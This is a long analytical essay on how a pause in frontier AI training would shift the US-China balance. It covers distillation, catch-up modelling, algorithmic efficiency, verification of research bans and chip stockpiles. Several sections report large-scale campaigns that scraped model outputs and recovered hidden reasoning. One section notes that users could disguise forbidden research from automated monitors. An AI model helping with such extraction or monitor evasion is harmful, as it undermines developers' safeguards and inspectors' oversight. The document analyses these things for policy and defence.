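Khan's estimate comes from Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The four estimates put the gain from copying at roughly three to seven months, but they are not all independent. ChinaTalk builds on IFP's work, and an industry estimate may come from companies that want the government to act against distillation.

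### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and other long tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

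The total rose more than tenfold between the two reports, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The White House also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken illicitly from American labs. China's embassy called the accusation entirely unfounded.

The size of a campaign is a poor guide to how much a lab learned from it. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's 180 million messages are 225 times as many, but a Chinese model already close to the American frontier has less to learn from each answer than DeepSeek's small model, which started far below its teacher.

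Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed". It says most distillation is fairly ordinary work, in which a lab uses another model to clean and refine its existing data.

### Whether copied answers produce the biggest gains

A more basic disagreement is about which stage of training improves a model most. Drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that labs mostly use distilled data, which comes from another model's outputs, to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts, so another model's outputs are of little use. Beren thinks the real jumps in capability happen at this stage.

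If so, chips would matter more to Chinese labs than copied answers, and blocking distillation would slow the labs less than IFP expects. Beren also suspects that Chinese labs choose distillation partly because it costs much less than paying people to write examples. If distillation were blocked, the labs might pay more for similar data, and their models might lose less ability than the estimates suggest.

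IFP takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that distillation lets Chinese labs benefit from American reinforcement learning without paying for it. The savings could be large because American firms now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

IFP and Beren could both be partly right. Copied answers might start a model at a higher level, so that it needs less practice to reach a given score. Researchers could test this by giving two otherwise identical models the same amount of reinforcement learning, after training only one of them on distilled data. The result would favor IFP's view if that model's advantage persisted after a long period of practice, and Beren's if it mostly disappeared.

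### Attempts to stop the copying

American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models write out before answering, and they try to detect large-scale collection of their models' outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been sharing information about suspected distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University.

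Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data because of its measures. OpenAI says that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Anthropic expects attackers to adapt. The measures may also cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

A 90 percent cut in the data Chinese labs collect might reduce what they learn by much less than 90 percent, because they still have what they collected earlier and may need only the best examples. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding less than mathematics, since customers have to receive the finished code. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs have followed American work most closely in coding.

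By late 2026, Chinese labs showed signs of falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that their lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new barriers to distillation.

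It is too early to credit those barriers, though. Washington was restricting Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. A wider gap might therefore come from less copying, less compute or the change in tests.

### How long catching up would take

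The estimates so far describe the lag, but the effect of a pause depends more on how long the follower would take to catch up. Gan connects the two with a simple formula, which applies to a one-sided halt or to a mutual pause in which the follower secretly keeps training.

Let *G* be the capability gap when the leader stops, and let *a* be the amount the follower gains each month from its own research. Knowledge spillovers add a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. The follower's monthly gain therefore starts at *a* + δ*G* and falls as the gap closes, because it has less left to learn from the leader.

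Since the leader is standing still, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

Solving this equation gives the gap after *t* months, where *G*₀ is the gap at the start:

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. If *u* = δ*G*₀/*a* stands for the ratio of spillovers to own research at the start, the catch-up time is:

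*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

The lag gives a second equation. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader covered the gap at its initial speed, so the lag equals *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag removes everything except *u*:

*T*\*/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Spillovers then supply *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

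Suppose, as before, that the follower trails by 7 points on Epoch's index and has been gaining 14 points a year. With *u* at 3.9, the follower's own research adds about 0.24 points a month and spillovers add about 0.93.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (points) | Follower's gain per month (points) | Share from spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.17 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.78 | 70% |
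| 6 | 2.2 | 0.53 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Without spillovers, it would need about 29 months to close the whole gap.

### Why the 80 percent is not a measurement

Nobody has observed how fast China would catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing, and scaling01 notes that such forecasts depend on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment of 12 months to find the share of progress that spillovers would have to supply, and describes that share as implied by the model.

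The share of the follower's progress that comes from spillovers changes considerably with the assumed lag, and just as much with the assumed catch-up time. With a 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. With a five-month lag and an eight-month catch-up time, it is about 64 percent. If the lag and the catch-up time are equal, it is zero.

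IFP's figures provide a rough check on Gan's 12 months. If China would be 13 months behind without distillation but would otherwise progress as fast as the United States, it could reach a frozen American frontier in about 13 months without copying. With copying, it is only 6.5 months behind, so it would probably need between 6.5 and 13 months. Gan's figure is within that range, but IFP's reasoning implies that China can advance much more on its own than Gan's does, so the two approaches would predict very different progress after China caught up.

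### What slower spillovers would change

Under Gan's formula, a policy that cut either the follower's own research or the rate of spillovers by 10 percent would lengthen a 12-month catch-up time by about 0.6 months, assuming a lag of six months.

He tests larger changes in a fuller model in which the follower's research speeds up over time. Halving the rate of spillovers lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent gives 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity gives 13.3. For halved spillovers, the simple formula would give a longer catch-up time, about 16.3 months, because it ignores the growth in the follower's research capacity.

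These results suggest that even a successful campaign against distillation would delay the follower by only a few months. If distillation supplied half of all spillovers and American companies stopped it completely, the follower would still catch up in about 15 months. The results don't show that blocking copying works better than restricting chips, because the cuts differ in kind and size, and Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either policy.

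### Reaching the frontier and passing it

Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never overtake it. In Gan's model, copying contributes nothing once the two countries are level, so in the 7-point example the follower would pass the frozen frontier at only 0.24 points a month, a fifth of its earlier speed.

mtslive, in *America First*, applies this to the race between the two countries. If Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, a slower American frontier doesn't mean that they will take over. Gan's one-sided results are even more striking. In his calibration, a leader that reduced capability research from 50 percent of its compute to just 0.86 percent could stay ahead indefinitely, although its lead would shrink. At 0.5 percent, with more of its compute going to safety research, the follower could overtake it after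 about 20 months.

A Chinese model could still overtake American models in particular skills before matching them overall. A White House memorandum in April argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this no longer holds consistently and cited GLM 5.1's cybersecurity abilities as an example. A lab can combine what it learns from several models with its own training, so the claim that a copy falls short of the original holds better for overall ability than for every task.

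### Copying during a mutual pause

If China complied with a research pause, its labs could not train on the outputs of American models, so the catch-up formula would not apply. The pause would also stop American labs from producing more capable models for Chinese labs to learn from.

Chinese labs might still save answers from American models during the pause and train on them when it ended. They would have longer than usual to study the same models, which companies now replace every few months. After a long pause, these answers might quickly bring Chinese labs close to the level American models had reached before it, though American labs would be training again by then. The amount they could save would depend on how well American companies protected their models.

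A threshold pause would leave more room for catching up legally, through distillation in runs below the limit or further training of open-weight models. But IFP argues that a small model benefits less from a large teacher, so a low limit would reduce the value of copying as well as the size of the runs. If the limit halved both the follower's own research and the spillovers it receives, the catch-up time in Gan's simple formula would double to 24 months. New discoveries during the pause could shorten that time by letting labs do more with small runs.

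A limit on capability would let China catch up even more, because it could use full-sized training runs. On Gan's assumptions, it might match the United States in about a year, and the agreement would then forbid it to go further.

China could also catch up by breaking the deal with a secret run above the limit. Gan's figure of 12 months applies to this case at the start of the pause, and the time gets shorter as compute grows. A secret run could also take China past the American models.

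Inspections would help the United States only against secret runs that broke the agreement. If China drew level through permitted runs, inspectors would find no violation, and the United States would have no grounds under the agreement to resume training. An American government that wanted to keep its lead would therefore have to negotiate tighter limits on small runs or distillation before it signed.

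### When American companies only delay releases

A release delay, which lets companies keep training models internally, has almost the opposite effect on copying. ChinaTalk expects it to preserve, and perhaps widen, the true American lead.

If American labs hold new models for two months before releasing them, and Chinese models trail the released ones by seven months, the true American lead is nine months. If American labs held their models for six months longer, Chinese labs would have older models to learn from. Those that relied entirely on released American models would still be seven months behind those models, so the true lead would grow to 15 months. Labs that made all their progress independently would be only one month behind the released models, and the true lead would stay at nine months. In the second case, someone who compared only public models might think China had nearly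 caught up, even though the true lead had not changed.

A mutual training halt would also stop American companies' internal models from improving, so it could not widen the true lead in this way. It might even help Chinese labs at first if American companies released models they had finished before the pause, because Chinese labs would then have new material to copy after frontier training had stopped. Under a threshold pause, they could use some of it immediately. How much China could learn in the first months would therefore depend partly on the pause's terms for finished but unreleased models.

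## Research that continues while training is halted

A follower that only copies can reach the leader's level but not pass it. New methods could take either country further, and people could keep looking for them while frontier training is halted. A threshold pause would leave this research legal, while a research pause would ban it but be hard to enforce. If one country found better methods than the other, the balance could shift even if neither trained a new frontier model.

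### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less compute. If training a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and training an equally good one takes 3 × 10²⁴ now, efficiency has tripled. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of 3x based on falling prices for open models. But Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, acknowledges a serious criticism of it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The study assumed that all labs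 had equally good software at any given time, and without that assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that a year of better algorithms and data improves frontier models as much as 6 times more training compute would. The study measured how much ability rises with compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. It attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithms and data. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times, largely depending on which Llama family sets the baseline.

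The highest figures are for catch-up progress and come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper tracks how the smallest training run to have reached that score changed between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score, and by almost 60 in a weighted average. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which one reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

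Catch-up is faster partly because labs can train small models on the outputs of a larger one. The catch-up rate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of ability falls. During a pause, today's frontier models would still be available to learn from, so this rate would be the better guide to when small training runs could match them. Going beyond those models, which the rate doesn't measure, would probably take longer.

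### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a threshold pause bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency triples each year. After two years, a run at the limit would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the pause began. That is more than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch speculatively estimates for GPT-5. Within two years, the limit would therefore permit a model at least as good as GPT-5, which it would have blocked at the start.

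If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after ln *k* / ln *g* years a run at the limit matches a day-one run *k* times larger. The table uses a run 50 times the limit (*k* = 50), which is about the size Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the rate describes | Value of a fixed run after two years | Time to match a run 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Invented slowdown during a pause | 2.25 times | 9.6 years |
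| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 9 times | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | Ability across many benchmarks | 36 times | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 256 times | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | Catch-up, weighted average | 3,600 times | 1.0 year |

Under the first row's assumption that a pause slows progress because labs can no longer run their largest experiments, a limit that would have lasted less than four years lasts almost ten. Negotiators could also lower the limit over time, but they would have to guess the rate.

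MIRI's draft agreement addresses this problem by restricting research as well as training. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

### Whether new methods need large experiments

The hypothetical slowdown is plausible only if progress depends on large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 that the 2024 study had found.

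They first removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7 times.

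They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolated to the size of notable 2023 training runs, the total gain since the LSTM reached 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a later correction to how labs divide compute between model size and training data. Both changes matter more in larger runs.

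If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few old ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap on run size would end that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits could also make discoveries harder to recognise, since a method that works very well in a large run may look ordinary in a small one.

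A typical threshold would still allow fairly large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2023 runs used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and even MIRI's strict limit is 77 times higher. Labs under that limit would keep the gains that existing methods already deliver at that scale, losing only the further gains from larger runs.

Critics who replied in 2026 accepted part of the argument. In February, Epoch AI objected that the first version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. The revised version extrapolates less far but has the same weakness. Ho also pointed out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. He estimates that progress, including later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times.

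*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) compares the gain from newer model designs, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the gain from newer datasets, from a small collection of web pages linked on Reddit to a much larger and more carefully filtered one. The newer datasets produced the larger gain in these small-scale tests, though Patel and Han call it a naive reading to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was data engineering. If data does matter most, a training pause might slow progress less, because labs could keep filtering text and building practice tasks for models. But better data might also help more in larger runs, which a pause would halt.

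During a pause, labs could collect many promising ideas without knowing which would work at the frontier. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to research cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). But people in the industry report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A country that collected more ideas would therefore have an advantage only if enough of them worked when tested later.

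### Which country would find more

Ho thinks labs with more compute are likely to discover more. Most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, reasoning models and the laws that predict how ability grows with compute all came from OpenAI and Google.

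The case for China is that a shortage of chips forces its labs to become efficient. DeepSeek developed new methods that save memory and reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. A lab with small runs can also try riskier ideas, because it loses far less from a failed experiment than a company with an enormous run. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes argues that chip controls push Chinese labs towards efficiency research. Ryan Greenblatt replies that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, so this effect probably cannot make up for having fewer chips.

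People often cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what a lab can do with less compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. But Llama may be an easy model to beat. A reader of the MIRI post said Meta used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. DeepSeek's most important innovations also worked best at scale, so they don't show that a lab could do without large training runs.

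Under a threshold pause, American labs could no longer test ideas in runs larger than Chinese labs can manage, because both would face the same limit. But American labs would still have far more chips for smaller experiments, so their advantage would be in how many ideas they could test. They would also have a stronger reason to work on efficiency, where Chinese labs have had more practice.

American labs would probably make more discoveries, though 16 times the compute would not produce 16 times as many. Suppose they triple their efficiency each year and Chinese labs only double theirs. After two years, the same amount of training compute would be nine times as effective in the United States and four times as effective in China, a relative gain of 2.25 times. If each doubling of compute equals a little over three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the American lead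 would grow by almost four months. That gain would be smaller if American methods spread to China, and larger if American labs kept learning from the efficiency research that Chinese labs publish.

### Research by existing AI systems

A ban on training would leave existing models running. Companies could use them to suggest new methods, write code for experiments and analyse the results. A research pause would forbid these uses, but the same models would still serve customers on the same kinds of chips.

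In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much this kind of research speeds up AI development. In their model, better methods produce more capable AI systems, which help to find still better methods. They calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though they see evidence that it is rising.

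The 9 percent figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and outsiders have little other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

A pause that froze model capabilities would break the feedback loop in which AI helps build models that are better at AI research. Existing models could still find better methods, but companies could not use those methods to build more capable models. AI would still speed up research, but the speedup would not grow each year. Under a threshold pause, part of the loop could survive, because efficiency gains might eventually let a lab train a small model that was better at AI research than its existing large models.

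The country with better models would still benefit during the pause. If the 9 percent gain held for every point of a 7-point American lead, researchers using the best American model would be about 1.8 times as productive as researchers using the best Chinese one. The difference would be smaller if Chinese labs used American models for their research. A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit how much either country gained from producing ideas and code faster.

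### What inspectors could check

Research is harder to observe than a large training run because much of it consists of people or AI systems thinking and writing code. The experiments may need only a few chips. MIRI's draft agreement would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight such chips, so a small team could do similar work without breaking the chip limit.

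Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on research. Some could start quickly because intelligence agencies and regulators already use them: rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and surveillance of organisations likely to cheat. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter to people working on a secret government project.

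Known companies would be easier to monitor. Automated systems could examine their code and the requests they send to AI models, and alert human inspectors only when something looked suspicious. Both kinds of monitoring need more work, because inspectors would have to know that a company had submitted all its code, and users might disguise forbidden research as ordinary tasks.

Inspectors could also examine training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This would make a secret discovery less useful, since a country could not apply it in its largest data centres without revealing it to inspectors. The country could still use the discovery in a data centre that inspectors had never found, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

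Few people can advance frontier AI, perhaps tens of thousands, so governments could at least decide whom to watch. A legal ban would also deter many of them from doing the research. Scher guesses that research effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate may apply better to private researchers than to those working secretly on a state's orders.

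Monitoring people would become less effective as AI took over more of the research. A country might then need only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model to continue research secretly, with few employees who could report it. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research, and thinks verification would be especially difficult if AI systems could already do most of the work when the agreement began.

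## Chips and power built up during a pause

Either country could openly build data centres during a pause. Unless the agreement also capped chip stockpiles, both could keep adding compute and use it for frontier training once the pause ended. The balance would shift towards the country whose stock of compute grew faster.

### What each country has now

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The measure leaves out memory, so it undervalues chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at running trained models for users.

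Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made there. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. The 16-to-1 ratio used earlier compares the two countries' top labs, which use only part of the total.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips abroad, out of about 20 million worldwide.

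| Source of Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total, which is close to Epoch's figure. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch. Another ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the compute China's AI services would need and also arrived at 2.8 million. He acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

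The figure for remote use is the least certain, because people outside the cloud companies know little about it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range at 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, though the upper figure is a ceiling rather than a likely value.

The national totals matter because a government could pool its country's chips during a pause. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project predicted that China would put two-thirds of its compute into a single national project. That project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent, at most twice as much. Pooling chips would also be less disruptive during a pause, since it wouldn't interrupt frontier training.

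### How fast the stocks are growing

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The amount sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Most AI chips go to the United States, so the American stock has probably grown at a similar rate. OpenAI's compute has grown faster, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

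Official Chinese figures suggest slower growth. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops in June 2025 (one exaflop is roughly a thousand H100s). The market research company IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year and 2,782 by 2028, or growth of about 39 percent a year. But a ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the total at the end of 2025 at 1,590 exaflops, about 50 percent more than IDC had expected. The speech may have counted different things, so the official figures are a poor basis for estimating growth.

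### Two invented scenarios

Suppose that American labs start a two-year pause with 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and that each country's labs keep the same share of its chips. Suppose too that the lead in models is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, and that a ratio of 16 to 1 is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress calculates. For a ratio *R*:

lead in months = 13 × log *R* / log 16

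Each doubling of the ratio then adds 3.25 months to the lead.

| Invented growth per year | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio after two years | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 3 times, China 2 times | 16 → 144 | 1 → 4 | 36 to 1 | About 17 months |
| Both 2 times | 16 → 64 | 1 → 4 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| United States 1.5 times, China 2.5 times | 16 → 36 | 1 → 6.25 | About 6 to 1 | About 8 months |

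These leads are too long to use as forecasts, because the formula leaves out copying and the observed lead is only about half of the 13 months it gives. The changes in the lead are more useful. The United States gains about four months in the top row and loses about five in the bottom one. These changes would be the same if the pause began at 7 to 1, since they depend only on how fast each stock grows. They would appear only after training resumed and labs had time to use the new chips.

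For American growth to fall to about 1.5 times a year, purchases would only have to stop growing. If a stock tripled last year, from one unit to three, its owners bought two units. Buying two more in each of the next two years would take it from three to seven. That is an increase of 2.3 times, about what growth of 1.5 times a year produces over two years.

China would find it much harder to multiply its compute by 2.5 each year. Starting from 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it would have to add 4.2 million in the first year, more than four times ChinaTalk's entire count of Chinese chipmakers' production. If American purchases stayed flat and Chinese compute grew at the rate IDC expected, the ratio would rise slightly, to about 19 to 1. China probably wouldn't gain much ground unless it could produce or import far more chips than it does now.

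### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor quickly. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028. China's two big memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, are having a record year, but no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

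The processors are also difficult to make. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to print the finest circuits in several passes, and fewer of its chips work. The AI Futures Project noted that an earlier Huawei system needed about twice as much silicon and twice as much memory as its Nvidia rival to deliver the same performance. A shortage of either therefore reduces Huawei's compute more than it would reduce Nvidia's.

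Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China, expecting Chinese AI processors to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2027 or 2028 and the most advanced memory to do so in 2028. It reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. The latter figure is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which reports that Huawei expected $12 billion for all of 2026. Four quarters at Futurum's figure would come to almost $19 billion. Revenue is also a weak measure of compute, because buyers with few alternatives may pay high prices for slow chips.

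Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that the company can't make enough to meet demand at home, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. If so, a training ban might not reduce Chinese chip production at all, because other customers are already waiting for the chips that Chinese labs would no longer want for training.

American companies also compete for scarce parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply chain as AI chip designers use more of the world's advanced processors, memory and packaging (the step that joins processor and memory). A pause would give suppliers time to expand, which could help American buyers more than Chinese ones, because export controls limit what China can buy.

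### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

Imports could increase China's stock of chips faster than its own factories can. In January, Washington began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it would deny them. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive.

By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, the Associated Press reports. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would have increased the compute available to Chinese companies by almost a third, and the full request would have more than doubled it.

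Beijing kept most of the H200 chips out to encourage companies to buy Chinese ones. In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same family to China in the quarter ended 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

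Beijing's import policy forces Chinese labs to train with fewer or weaker chips. That would matter less during a pause, when the labs couldn't use the H200s for frontier training anyway, so Beijing might favour Huawei even more. But if Beijing wanted to build up compute for when training resumed, it could instead let the 600,000 chips in. That would add about a fifth to Chinese companies' compute without Washington approving another sale.

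### Whether companies would keep building

Some argue that a training ban would remove much of the reason to buy chips. AI labs pay for the largest data centres because they expect each new model to be more valuable than the last. If labs stopped ordering chips, chipmakers would build fewer factories and might spend less on designing better chips. Chipmakers have been slow to expand even during a boom, possibly because they fear being left with unused factories.

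The other side expects demand from other customers to replace the chip demand lost from frontier training. People would still use existing models, and chipmakers sell to many companies besides the leading labs. Both governments would also have a strategic reason to stockpile chips before training resumed.

OpenAI's compute use gives some idea of how much a pause could reduce demand for new chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. If a research pause freed all of the research and training half, customer use growing 2.5-fold a year would fill it in about nine months. At 1.5-fold growth, that would take around 20 months, and OpenAI would need few new chips during most of a two-year pause. A threshold pause would free less compute.

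In November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Washington's new export rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company had so many unfilled orders that its total revenue would not suffer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Her reply supports the view that other buyers would replace lost ones. But a training pause would test that view much more severely than the export rule, because it would affect the American labs whose orders make up part of the backlog.

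Construction times would delay the effect of any fall in demand. Epoch AI estimated how long companies wait between planning an investment and using the compute it buys.

| What has to happen | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | About 2 years |
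| Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | 4–5 years |

By these estimates, much of the compute that arrived in the first year or two of a pause would come from projects started before it. Owners could cancel chip orders or leave buildings half finished, but they would lose some of the money they had already spent. The waits can also be much shorter. For example, xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

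Epoch's analysis also suggests that a longer pause would slow American building. Investors rarely pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They fund a smaller one, then decide whether to continue based on how much the resulting models earn. During a pause, companies couldn't show what a bigger training run could earn, so investors would have to judge by the returns on existing models. Even without a pause, Epoch expected each tenfold increase in a lab's compute to add about a year to the wait, which could delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

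A long pause could slow the American buildup of chips and power more than the Chinese one, though China would still have far fewer chips. Beijing wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers whether or not its labs are training, and Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. American companies have shareholders who may not want to pay for idle chips. In a shorter pause of a year or two, American companies would still receive much of what they had already ordered, so the ratio of American to Chinese chips would be more likely to hold or rise.

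### Electricity and local opposition

China builds power plants faster than the United States, but for now chip supply limits its compute more than electricity supply does. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Reports of unused data centres in China also suggest that buildings and power are not what its labs need most.

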